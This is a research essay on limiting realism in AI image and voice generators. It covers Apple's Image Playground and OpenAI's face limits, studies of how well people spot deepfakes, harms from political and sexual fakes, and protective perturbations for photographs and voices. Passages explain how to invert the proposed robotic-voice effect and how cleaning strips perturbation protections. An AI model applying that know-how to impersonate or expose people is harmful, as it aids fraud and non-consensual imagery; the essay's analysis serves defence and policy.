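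Apple released Image Playground to the public in December 2024. PetaPixel's *Apple’s Text-to-Image AI ‘Image Playground’ Targets Fun, not Photorealism* (2024) welcomed Apple's caution on behalf of photographers. But the same software update connected Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to ChatGPT, so people could still make more realistic images on Apple's phones. In a forum thread called *Image Playground sucks*, one user complained about the cartoons and another suggested asking ChatGPT through Siri for something more realistic.

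Image Playground had no way to make realistic pictures for nine months, until Apple added ChatGPT to the app in September 2025 with an "Any Style" option. AppleInsider's *Image Playground gets realistic AI image generation in iOS 27* (2026) notes that an Apple support document suggested asking for "a realistic image of a stork" for a baby shower invitation.

Apple's own generator followed on 8 June 2026, when Apple announced a new model that could make photorealistic images (Apple, 2026). The model runs on servers instead of the user's device, and Apple limits how many images people can make each day because of the computing it needs. Every image carries SynthID, Google's hidden watermark. Apple released the new software on 14 September.

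In advice to families, Apple's *Create original images with Image Playground on Mac* recommends realistic images only for people aged 18 or over and tells parents how to block image generation. Apple's store page for the app, *Bring Your Ideas to Life*, rates the whole app 13+.

The app still doesn't respond to the names of famous people such as Taylor Swift, but users can import a photo instead, according to MacRumors' *Everything You Need to Know About Image Playground*. The name restriction doesn't protect people who aren't famous. In *Generating Images of Real People Without Their Consent*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the writer objected that anyone who found a picture of them online could make "a photo of me doing whatever they want", and asked Apple at least to show a warning.

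Apple has kept and even tightened its control of the menu. It withdrew ImageCreator, a software component that other companies' apps had used to make pictures, according to a notice quoted in *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27* (2026). Those apps must now open Apple's image screen or use a different service. Apple could restore the old limit in every app that uses its screen.

### What users disliked

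Many early users thought Image Playground was a toy. Toback (2025), in a first-impressions post on a Duke University site, compared it to a children's game and wondered what it was for. A reviewer on Apple's store called it "the cheap toy version of an image generator" and found its pictures of cats and flowers far too cartoonish.

The style of Apple's Image Playground protected viewers from being fooled, but it also made the pictures less useful to the people who asked for them. A member of a forum for Mac enthusiasts wrote in the thread *Image Playground* that the output was "just screaming" that AI had made it, which left few places to reuse it. Sparks, in *Apple’s Image Playground*, a review of the test version, also found that nobody could mistake the pictures for anything but AI, and thought Apple had intended this.

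Other complaints were unrelated to style. The app refused to draw Sparks's friend holding a Mac mini, an Apple computer. Reviewers in the app store described mismatched eyes, poor likenesses and people shown only from the shoulders up.

Tom's Guide's *I tested Apple Image Playground vs Google Pixel Studio* gave both apps the same five descriptions of people, and Google's won every time. But in three of the five rounds, the reviewer had set Google's app to a 3D cartoon, anime or video-game style. Apple's app lost those rounds because it left out things the reviewer had asked for, such as glowing blue eyes or a battlefield. Customers might have liked a better cartoon generator much more, so Apple's experience doesn't prove that they reject stylization itself.

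### Why Apple changed course

Apple said the new version gave people "new powerful ways" to bring their imagination to life, and Leslie Ikemoto, a director at Apple, called it a major upgrade. The company's announcement doesn't mention deepfakes or explain why the earlier worry no longer applied, so outsiders can only infer Apple's reasons.

Weatherbed (2026), in *Apple is embracing the fantasy of AI photo editing*, suggested that Apple may have begun allowing realistic pictures because it had adopted the SynthID watermark. Apple had previously labelled its pictures with its own system, which, as far as she knew, no other major platform used. OpenAI had recently adopted SynthID too, and people could check a picture for it by uploading it to Google's Gemini. Weatherbed noted that much synthetic imagery online still carries no label. Her theory explains why Apple might have felt safer in 2026,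 but the watermark can't be the whole explanation, because Image Playground had already offered realistic pictures through ChatGPT the year before.

Others thought Apple was catching up with its rivals. AppleInsider wrote that people had come to expect realistic pictures from an image generator. eWeek's *Apple's Image Playground Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade Yet* (2026) said the cartoons had increasingly looked dated beside what OpenAI and Google offered. This explanation is plausible and fits the order of events, since Apple first used a rival's realistic generator and then built realism into its own.

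Apple may also have had a technical reason. The first version generated images on the user's device. According to iDrop News' *Image Playground Grows Up with Photorealistic AI in iOS 27*, running the new generator there would be too demanding even for Apple's chips. Apple may therefore have had no photorealistic model good enough to release in 2024, which would have made its principle easy to keep. The executives could still have been sincere about deepfakes.

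A reader commenting on MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* asked whether Apple hadn't once ruled out photorealism to prevent manipulative fakes. Amateur Photographer's *In my opinion Apple is about to take a very dangerous step* accused the company of claiming to be different while steadily embracing AI. Reviews of Image Playground improved, though. By late November, AppleInsider's *Image Playground is finally decent, and it's about time* (2026) called it worth using, and credited easier editing as well as better pictures.

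### Making a voice sound like a robot

A robotic voice is the closest equivalent in speech to a cartoon. Schneier and Raghavan propose distorting finished AI speech with a ring modulator, set to a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz (cycles per second) and a strength of at least 20 percent.

A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. At a strength below 100 percent, some of the plain voice remains. One common way to write this is:

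y(t) = x(t) × [1 + d cos(2πft)]

Here x(t) is the original voice at time t, f is the frequency of the added tone, d is its strength, or depth, and y(t) is what the listener hears. When f is 30 Hz and d is 25 percent, the voice's amplitude swings between 75 and 125 percent of normal 30 times a second.

Multiplying two tones creates new ones at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. If the "voice" is a single tone of 200 Hz, the formula becomes:

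y(t) = cos(2π × 200t) + 0.125 cos(2π × 170t) + 0.125 cos(2π × 230t)

The original tone is still there, along with new tones at 170 and 230 Hz, each with an eighth of its amplitude. In a real voice, a steady sung or spoken vowel at 200 Hz also contains tones at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on, and each of these gains its own pair of new tones, 30 Hz above and below. Human voices don't normally produce tones at those frequencies, so the result sounds rough or metallic. The effect should also be audible over the phone, because ordinary phone lines cut off most sound below about 300 Hz but carry the higher tones and the new ones beside them.

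The two authors tried this on an AI-generated podcast, using a 50-line program that Anthropic's Claude wrote. They published samples at 30 Hz with depths of 25 and 40 percent. The BBC used roughly the same frequency in the 1960s for the Daleks, the villains of *Doctor Who*, which is partly why the authors expect people to recognise the sound as a robot's.

They also say the effect leaves speech intelligible, but some readers of Schneier's blog disagreed. One found the voices grating, and another could listen to only part of each clip through headphones because it hurt. A reader with slightly poor hearing found the stronger sample almost too garbled to follow, and another warned that some people with hearing problems would understand almost nothing. These are a few volunteers' reactions to a quick demonstration, and the authors expect the industry to test for better settings. Hearing loss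 is still a serious objection to a compulsory minimum, because somebody who has to phone a bank can't choose a company with a clearer robot voice.

Several readers said the samples sounded like an over-compressed audiobook or an online call about to drop, not like a robot. If most people hear the effect this way, listeners will mistake an AI for a person on a bad line, and a person on a bad line for an AI. Readers instead proposed flatter, less expressive voices, or having the bot begin by saying that it is a bot. A spoken notice is clearer, but it doesn't help someone who hears only a one-second clip, and the signal was meant to work even on clips that short.

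The effect would also be easy to undo, although the authors don't discuss this. Anyone who knows the settings can divide the distorted signal by the same factor:

x(t) = y(t) / [1 + d cos(2πft)]

At a depth of 25 percent the divisor never falls below 0.75, so the division always works. The person also has to find where the added tone's cycle begins, which software can do by trial and error. If every company used the same settings, one small program could clean up all their voices, though slight damage would remain where a phone or file format had compressed the sound.

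A fraudster would more likely use a generator without the effect. "We don't expect scammers to follow our proposal," the authors write. One reader compared the idea to the "evil bit", a joke internet standard from 2003 under which attackers would label their own traffic as malicious. The authors want people who use mainstream services to know when they are talking to a machine.

That is a reasonable aim for customer service lines and sales calls. It protects much less against fraud and could help a fraudster. Once people have learned that AI voices buzz, they may trust a cloned voice because it doesn't buzz.

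### OpenAI's limits on faces

In April 2022, OpenAI began letting a small group of people try DALL-E 2 and asked them not to share photorealistic images that included faces. This rule governed only users' conduct, and it was narrower than a full limit on realism because they could still share a realistic picture of a kitchen. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) linked the rule to biases the model had learned from its training data. She wrote on 18 May that OpenAI thought the rule had been effective and planned to continue it.

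OpenAI lifted the rule on 21 June. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) adds that the company had feared fake pictures of celebrities and politicians would be used for fraud. OpenAI replaced the rule with two blocks, which it described in an email quoted in Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*. DALL-E 2 would reject attempts to depict any public figure, where previously it had rejected only politicians. It would also refuse to generate similar faces from uploaded photos.

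OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* shows that the ban on uploads was still in force when the company opened the service to more people that summer. OpenAI ended the ban in September, after three months, saying that it had improved its safety system and that users had asked for the change. People missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photos. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) reports that a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to help patients picture their results.

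OpenAI took a similar approach in September 2025 with Sora 2, its video generator. The *Sora 2 System Card* says the company restricted all video uploads, and uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, as part of "an iterative approach to safety". Similarly, Google's Pixel Studio at first couldn't make pictures of people from a description. Tom's Guide reports that Google wanted protections in place before allowing such pictures, and it had allowed them by the time of the 2025 comparison.

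These companies started with a strict limit and loosened it as they gained confidence in other safeguards. OpenAI described this approach openly, so it would be unfair to say that they broke a promise. But a limit that a company plans to relax can only delay misuse of its product, and how useful the delay is depends on how good the replacement safeguards are.

### Why the banknote checks lasted longer

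| Limit | Introduced | Lifted | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2: users asked not to share realistic faces | April 2022 | June 2022 | About 2 months |
| DALL-E 2: no uploads of faces | June 2022 | September 2022 | 3 months |
| Image Playground: no realistic style from any model | December 2024 | September 2025 | 9 months |
| Image Playground: no realistic style from Apple's own model | December 2024 | September 2026 | 21 months |
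| Photoshop: no detailed images of marked banknotes | By January 2004 | Still in force | More than 22 years |

These are only a few products, and a company gets less press for keeping a limit than for dropping it. Even so, the gap between months and decades is too large for chance differences in news coverage to explain.

The most likely reason is that stylization affects every picture, whereas the banknote check rarely gets in an honest customer's way. During the DALL-E 2 preview, OpenAI flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and its reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those as violations. That is fewer than one in 6,600 of the downloaded or shared images. If roughly the same rate held for a product that allowed only cartoons, the limit would restrict thousands of acceptable pictures for each one that broke the rules. The real rate of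 misuse may have been higher, since OpenAI had chosen its early users and couldn't catch everything.

The ban on uploading faces tests this explanation. Like the banknote check, it covered only one kind of picture, but people photograph their families more often than banknotes, so many customers ran into the ban, and it lasted three months. Blocks on celebrities' names have been easier to keep, presumably because fewer people need those names for anything important.

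Limiting realism put Apple at a greater competitive disadvantage than blocking banknotes had put Adobe. Some of Photoshop's rivals blocked banknotes too, but Google, Samsung and OpenAI offered realistic pictures while Apple limited its generator. No organisation like the CBCDG had asked Apple's rivals to adopt the same limit, so customers who wanted realistic pictures could go to any of them.

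## Which harms shrink when fakes look less real?

Stylization makes every picture less useful to honest customers, so it is worth using only if it prevents serious harm. It should work best against frauds and hoaxes, which fail unless somebody believes them, and much less well against sexual images and harassment, which can hurt people even when everyone knows the pictures are fake.

The table sorts six kinds of misuse by how much each depends on somebody believing the fake. It assumes that the misuser can't switch to an unrestricted generator.

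| Misuse | Dependence on belief | What stylization would remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud | Almost total | Cloned voices and faces of relatives or bosses | Text messages and human impostors |
| Forged documents and receipts | Almost total | Convincing photos of papers or damaged goods | Forgeries made in ordinary design software |
| Political deception | High for invented events, lower for smears | Invented footage | False captions, re-edited clips, written lies |
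| Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Partial | The fear that others will think the images are real | Humiliation and loss of control |
| Harassment | Low | Fabricated evidence against the target | Insulting caricatures |
| Mass-produced junk | Low | Fake footage of animals or disasters | Endless cartoons |

This ranking is a judgement, and the evidence for it is much better in some rows than in others.

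### How often people mistake fakes for the real thing

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test of generated pictures. The team made more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, kept 450 of the more convincing ones and mixed them with 149 photographs. In the main phase, about 37,600 visitors to a public website judged the images one at a time. They recognised 76 percent of the fakes and 74 percent of the photographs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. These figures exclude images that almost everybody got right.

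People who saw a generated image for one second judged it correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for those who had 20 seconds. Hand-picked fakes were harder to spot than 84 percent of the images that the same prompts produced without selection, so a patient forger has an advantage. Portraits were the hardest images to judge, probably because a single face against a blurred background gives a program few chances to make a mistake.

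In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 participants only on difficult cases, mostly simple portraits, and they scored 54 percent. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites earlier work in which people judged certain AI faces to be human more often than they did photographs of real people.

Fake video is now about as hard to spot as fake still pictures. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). The participants were right 62.5 percent of the time. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) reports a smaller test in which 87 people were right 60 percent of the time overall but only 43 percent of the time for clips made from a written description, so they took most of those for real footage.

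Cloned voices are even harder to tell from real ones. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 voices with a commercial service, using about four minutes of recordings for each. When listeners heard all the types of voice together, they judged 70 percent of the clones and 72 percent of the real voices to be human.

As in the banknote experiments, these participants knew that some items were fake, and several of the generators are now out of date. People are therefore probably worse at spotting fakes in daily life than they were in these tests.

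Obvious changes of style make fakes easier to spot. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people sorted real clips from altered ones and were right 75.3 percent of the time. They caught clips with a conspicuous change of style more easily than clips in which software had filled in part of the frame. A full cartoon style should be easier to recognise than either.

### Fraud and forged papers

A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice needs the parent to recognise it. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports that the typical listener judged a real speaker and that speaker's clone to be the same person in 83 percent of pairs, compared with 11 percent for two different speakers with similar voices. A heavy robotic effect would ruin the impersonation, but the fraudster could still text the parent, pretending to be the daughter on a new phone.

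A milder limit, such as a fixed menu of invented voices, would allow more fraud. Lavan and colleagues also tested invented voices, and listeners judged about 40 percent of them to be human. The rate for clones was much higher, but a caller who claims to work for the victim's bank doesn't need to sound like anyone the victim knows.

Forged documents raise a problem of definition. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) is a collection of 600 generated images that imitate receipts, certificates, official notices, screenshots and similar formats. In *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), 20 people rated a sample of 1,000 generated images without knowing how they had been made. Images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored consistently high for credibility in all of these formats.

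A screenshot or a certificate consists of text, lines and logos, so a generator restricted to "illustration" could draw a convincing one without producing anything that resembles a photograph. To prevent these forgeries, stylization would have to make documents look hand-drawn too, which would annoy people who want a poster or an invitation. Forgers could also return to ordinary design software, which already produces straight lines and clean type.

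### Political lies work without good video

Realism may not be what makes political lies persuasive. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested whether a fake video convinces more people than the same lie in writing, using an invented scandal about the American politician Elizabeth Warren. Among 5,724 people surveyed in 2020, the scandal deceived 42 percent of those who saw it as a video, 44 percent of those who heard it as audio and 42 percent of those who read it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

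Plausibility mattered much more. In a second experiment, only 21 percent of participants spotted a fake clip of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax, while 89 percent spotted one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation.

Other studies had similar results. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) reports two experiments in which political disinformation was no more credible in audiovisual form. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish study in which an undergraduate's deepfakes made people less willing to vote for the politicians shown, but were not consistently more effective than plain text.

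In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) compared cruder and more sophisticated fakes. They showed each of 802 Austrians one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One post was a genuine interview clip, and the other three claimed that she favoured Christian refugees. Of those three, one was the same clip with a false caption, one was the clip spliced with audio from other interviews (a "cheapfake"), and one was a deepfake made with a phone app and a voice imitator.

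| Version | Belief that she favours Christian refugees (1–7) | Opinion of her integrity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| False caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 4.01 | 3.54 |

People found the deepfake the least credible of the four, but it still shifted their beliefs. The cheapfake shifted them at least as much. Only the deepfake clearly damaged her reputation, although the difference between its effect and the cheapfake's was too small to be reliable.

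Most of the fakes in these experiments had visible flaws, so the researchers were comparing text with mediocre video. Weikmann and colleagues cite two studies of high-quality deepfakes in which people found the fake as credible as a genuine video. A convincing fake may therefore persuade more people than these results suggest, but experiments have not yet clearly shown that it persuades more people than a well-written lie.

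Disbelief doesn't fully protect the target either. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study of more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters. Viewers mostly doubted it but still thought less of her. A fact-check reduced belief further but didn't repair her reputation. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

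According to Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement*, University of Bristol researchers similarly found that a video's content influenced people who had read a warning that it was fake and said they believed the warning. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) labelled statements by President Biden as real or fake in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, and 204 participants later recalled 93.8 percent of the fakes correctly. People can apparently remember that a video is false and still hold it against the person in it.

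Stylization would therefore take invented footage away from political liars but leave them most of their other options. These experiments didn't include cartoons, but stylization might also weaken smears that work on people who don't believe them, since a cartoon Pelosi gives viewers less to remember than a lifelike one.

### Sexual images that nobody believes

Some of the harm from NCII depends on viewers believing the images are real, and some doesn't. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, interviewed 15 Australian victims and 10 perpetrators. Victims worried that other people would think the images were real, and felt it was up to them to prove otherwise. One described severe anxiety about "the constant potential for something like that being shared". If the image were obviously a cartoon, victims would be relieved of most of the burden of proof,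 and a blackmailer's threat would be weaker.

Victims also described shame, a loss of self-worth and damage to family relationships. Some of these harms don't depend on anyone being deceived. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that people who knew the content was fake still blamed and shunned women. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes humiliation and a sense of violation among victims of wholly synthetic images, and cites a survey in which 84 percent of teenagers and young adults recognised deepfake nudes as harmful to the person shown.

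Disclaimers do little to change this. In a representative survey of American adults, labeling deepfakes as fictional made nonsexual ones seem less wrongful, but not sexual ones. Lisa Lazard said in an Open University discussion that fan communities that make sexual fakes of celebrities usually already post notices saying the images are fake.

Stylization may still help here. A labelled deepfake shows a lifelike naked body with the victim's face on it, unlike a cartoon. Most victims would probably find the cartoon less distressing, but these studies of labels can't settle that because they didn't cover drawings.

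Several laws treat lifelike images differently from drawings. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 covers computer-made intimate images of adults only if a reasonable person could not distinguish them from authentic ones. In England and Wales, the offence of sharing intimate images, as Parliament rewrote it in 2023, covers photographs, films and computer-made images that appear to be photographs or films. The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women is less explicit. It covers manipulated material that makes it "appear as though" somebody is engaged in sexual activity, and its preamble refers to deepfakes that look authentic.

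A sexual cartoon of a real adult therefore falls outside the American and English offences, and perhaps outside the European one, although harassment or defamation laws may still apply. The rules on images of children are stricter. American federal law covers obscene drawings and cartoons of minors, and England and Wales prohibit possession of some non-photographic sexual images of children.

If a company relied on stylization alone, its product could therefore generate degrading pictures of real adults that the main criminal offences don't cover. The company would still need to block sexual pictures of real people in every style.

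### Harassment and junk

Most harassment needs even less realism than NCII. A classmate who circulates fifty generated caricatures of someone wants to humiliate them, and a sketch or cartoon can do that. Whether viewers believe an image is real matters mainly when the harasser fabricates evidence, such as a photograph of a teacher apparently taking drugs. Stylization would make such evidence much harder to fabricate but would do little about the caricatures.

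Mass-produced junk makes money from attention, which a cartoon can attract too. But some of it relies on looking real, such as clips of wild animals doing things they never do. Xue and colleagues found that people who were overconfident in their judgements were more willing to share the videos and more inclined to call them human-made. This is only a correlation, and people were generally reluctant to share any of the clips. Stylization would probably prevent some false beliefs about animals and glaciers without reducing the amount of junk.

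### Two opposed claims about realism

One objection to realism limits is that crude fakes do most of the damage. *Deepfakes and cheap fakes* examines how much of today's manipulation is new. According to research that Weikmann and colleagues review, the most common visual falsehood is a genuine picture with a false caption, followed by simple edits, with deepfakes last. One study they cite found misinformation in 20 percent of Facebook images about American politics, mainly in memes, altered photos and pictures taken out of context.

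The objection that fakes can deceive people without looking real is largely right for political lies. Fake video has shown no clear advantage over text, and a false caption is easy to write. Crude banknotes also pass when nobody looks closely. But the counts of fakes behind this objection mostly predate good generators, and they measure how common each type of fake is, not how much harm it does.

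Surveys of political posts also miss other kinds of misuse, including nearly all deepfake pornography. Flynn and colleagues cite estimates that 96 to 98 percent of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that about 99 percent of the people in them are women. A false caption can't show a particular woman naked or imitate her voice on the phone.

The dates don't quite fit the opposite claim, that realism turned sexual fakes from a niche abuse into a common one. Amateur face-swap videos became widely known in November 2017, and edited photographs are much older. Those methods often required skill and many pictures of the victim. Flynn and colleagues cite an estimate that a person can now make a one-minute pornographic video from a single clear photograph in about 25 minutes, for free.

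In interviews, perpetrators said that the tools were easy to get and that they felt anonymous. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised images that users of the social network X requested from its chatbot, also points to lower costs and lower technical barriers. Ease therefore looks like the bigger change, though realism improved over the same years and nobody can fully separate the two.

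The distinction matters because stylization makes fakes less realistic but no harder to make. A nudifier app that produced only cartoons would still work in seconds from one photograph. Most users who mainly want a believable nude would lose interest, but many who mainly want to humiliate someone would carry on. Interviews with ten perpetrators can't show which group is larger.

### Would people trust whatever looks real?

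If the popular tools produced only cartoons, people might start to assume that anything lifelike was genuine. Realistic fakes from tools without a limit would then be more effective. This false-reassurance objection also applies to robotic voices.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan measured the effect for labels. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had happened. Two groups saw a label on three of the six. The labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and belief in unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much.

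By that ratio, labelling would increase total belief in fakes once unlabelled fakes outnumbered labelled ones by more than roughly five to one, assuming the rise applied equally to all unlabelled fakes and stayed the same however rare labels were. But the rise would probably shrink as labels became rarer, because people would have less reason to draw conclusions from a missing one.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge true and false claims, some of each with real photographs and some with AI images. When labels were in use, people were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but they were also more likely to believe false claims with real photographs and less likely to believe true claims with AI images.

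The study summarises people's ability to tell true claims from false ones with a standard measure:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small drop that was barely statistically significant. People seem to have used the labels as a shortcut, taking labelled claims to be false and unlabelled ones to be true.

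The objection is still untested for stylization. The effect could be weaker, because people have long seen cartoons next to photographs without concluding that the photographs must be real. It could be stronger if companies advertised that AI pictures always look like cartoons. An experiment could test this by showing one group a feed of stylized AI pictures and another a feed of realistic ones, then asking both to judge the same lifelike fakes.

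If people came to expect AI pictures to look artificial, they would trust realistic video more, and politicians would find it harder to dismiss genuine footage as fake. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes a "liar's dividend", in which politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as fake. The excuse already worked less well against video than against written reports. However, greater trust in realistic video would also make it easier for somebody else to frame a politician with a good fake.

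## Can a person's face or voice be protected the way a banknote is?

A generator could block imitations of people who haven't agreed to be imitated, instead of making every picture look artificial. Like the banknote check, this would stop one kind of image and leave the rest alone. It could also prevent humiliating cartoons of real people, which stylization allows.

The banknote check has the advantage that the issuer designs the thing it wants to protect. A central bank can print a signal into its notes, give manufacturers a detector for that signal, and withdraw old notes that lack it. It also issues only a handful of designs, and notes of the same design differ in little more than serial number and wear.

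Nobody designs faces, so unlike banknotes they carry no printed mark for software to detect. A face also looks different in every photograph, and there are more than eight billion of them. Software can often recognise a face, but recognition doesn't establish whether the person agreed to the picture. Detecting the mark on a banknote is enough to establish both that the picture shows money and that the issuer restricts copying.

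### Adding a signal to a photograph

Researchers have tried to protect photographs with protective perturbations, which are small changes to a picture's pixels that disrupt attempts to edit or imitate it with an AI model. Unlike the CDS watermark, which works only in software that looks for it, a perturbation is supposed to work even when the toolmaker doesn't cooperate.

Many image models first compress a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent code, and then work on the code. One common kind of perturbation spoils the compression. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, describe it as a search for the changes δ that minimise:

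‖E(x + δ) − z‖²

Here x is the original photograph, E is the compression step, and z is the code of something unrelated, such as a plain grey picture. The software adjusts each pixel slightly to move the photograph's code towards z, and repeats this about 100 times. It cannot change any colour value by more than a fixed limit, typically 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person still sees the same face, perhaps with a faint texture, but the model receives a misleading code.

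Artists were among the first to use these tools, hoping to stop models from copying their style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested three popular ones: Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, the last of which was designed for photographs of people. The researchers protected 18 images by each of ten artists, used ordinary image processing to try to remove the protection, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. Workers on a paid task site then compared the imitations with others made from unprotected art.

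The protection had achieved nothing if the volunteers preferred the imitations from protected art half the time, and had worked if they almost never did. The best cleaning method reached a median of more than 40 percent against each of the three tools. Glaze was weak even without cleaning. The volunteers preferred 30 percent of the imitations made from uncleaned Glaze-protected art, probably because the team had used a slightly different fine-tuning program from the one Glaze's developers had tested.

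Hönig and colleagues argue that better software can't fully solve this, because the artist has to act first. Once someone has downloaded a picture, its protection can't change, but they can wait for a better tool to remove it. Glaze's developers responded with a version aimed at these methods, but it did nothing for pictures already online. A central bank can withdraw old notes from circulation, but nobody can withdraw a photograph that strangers have saved, or one that a friend posted without protection.

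### How well newer protections hold up

A perturbation can also lose its effect without anyone attacking it. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) compressed 100 protected portraits and shrank them to half size, much as a phone or website might. They then compared AI edits of these portraits with AI edits of the unprotected originals, using a similarity score where 1 means identical.

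For a protection called DF-RAP, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.88, so most of the disruption had gone. DF-RAP was designed to withstand the compression that social networks apply, and it withstood compression alone fairly well. Another protection, FaceLock, lost much less of its disruption, and its score rose from 0.52 to 0.60.

Kim and colleagues think perturbations are easy to remove because they put too much energy into very fine detail, where natural photographs have little. BlurGuard blurs the added noise by different amounts in different parts of the picture, so it blends in with the existing detail. They tried seven cleaning methods on each picture and counted only the one that weakened the protection most. The scores below measure how far the protection pushed the AI edits away from normal ones, so higher is better.

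| Protection | Before cleaning | After the most effective cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |

BlurGuard kept nearly all of its effect after cleaning, but that effect was much smaller to begin with. On 80 pictures of animals and objects, its score after cleaning was only about 10 percent higher than the next best. On portraits in which the model repainted the surroundings, its lead was 22 percent.

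The strongest recent results for faces come from Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*. Older methods may need anything from several seconds to many minutes per photograph. Theirs takes about one second, because a model trained in advance generates the perturbation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on four photographs of each person and scored the pictures it then produced:

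score = (share of pictures with a detectable face) × (similarity of those faces to the real person)

A low score means that the model failed to learn the person's appearance. The table gives averages for ten people.

| What happened to the photographs | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.406 | 0.070 |
| Ordinary JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.123 |
| Compression of a type not used in training the protection | 0.437 | 0.221 |
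| One of the strongest known cleaning methods | 0.408 | 0.411 |
| Nothing, but the imitator used a later model, SDXL | 0.662 | 0.461 |

This protection survives ordinary sharing much better than its predecessors, but strong cleaning removes it completely. The last row may matter more in the long run, because the later model made a better likeness from protected photographs (0.461) than the older model made from unprotected ones (0.406). Anyone who protects a photograph today therefore has to worry about every model released while copies of the photograph exist.

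Park and colleagues also tested a single pattern added to every photograph, which is closer to a banknote mark. Multiplying their averages gives a score of about 0.19 for the shared pattern and 0.07 for patterns made to fit each picture, where lower means better protection. The shared pattern roughly halved the unprotected score, but it was much weaker than the fitted ones. One printed pattern can protect millions of banknotes because the copier's maker has agreed to look for it. Without such an agreement, the pattern has to disrupt the model itself, and it works best when it fits the particular photograph.

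More capable models may also make protections easier to remove. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that larger and more advanced general-purpose image models were better at removing them.

### Protecting a voice

Similar methods for speech add noise that listeners hardly notice but that misleads the part of a cloning program that identifies the speaker. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) adds most of the noise where louder sounds nearby should hide it. Xu applied the method to 500 recordings of 100 speakers, cloned the voices and checked whether speaker-verification software rejected the clones.

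The software rejected more than 90 percent of the clones made with one cloning program, even after Xu had processed the protected recordings in any one of four ordinary ways. With another program, it rejected between 43 and 68 percent, depending on the verification system. It rejected an average of 71.5 percent of clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose workings Xu couldn't inspect. With AntiFake, an older protection, it rejected 81.8 percent of these clones, but AntiFake made the recordings sound much worse.

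A rate of 71.5 percent is less reassuring for someone with many recordings online. If the results for different clips were independent, an impostor with five clips would have about an 81 percent chance of getting at least one clone accepted. Xu measured whether clones fooled software, and a clone that a bank's system rejects might still fool the customer's family.

Voice protections have the same weakness as those for pictures. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three voice protections against six cloning methods. The protections worked until somebody cleaned the audio. Existing cleaning tools removed much of the added noise but also distorted the speaker's voice, which made the clones worse. The team then developed a cleaning method that restored more of the original voice. They found it hard to design noise that would survive this method, even with full knowledge of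 how it worked. Xu's tests didn't include the new method.

### Checking for consent inside the tool

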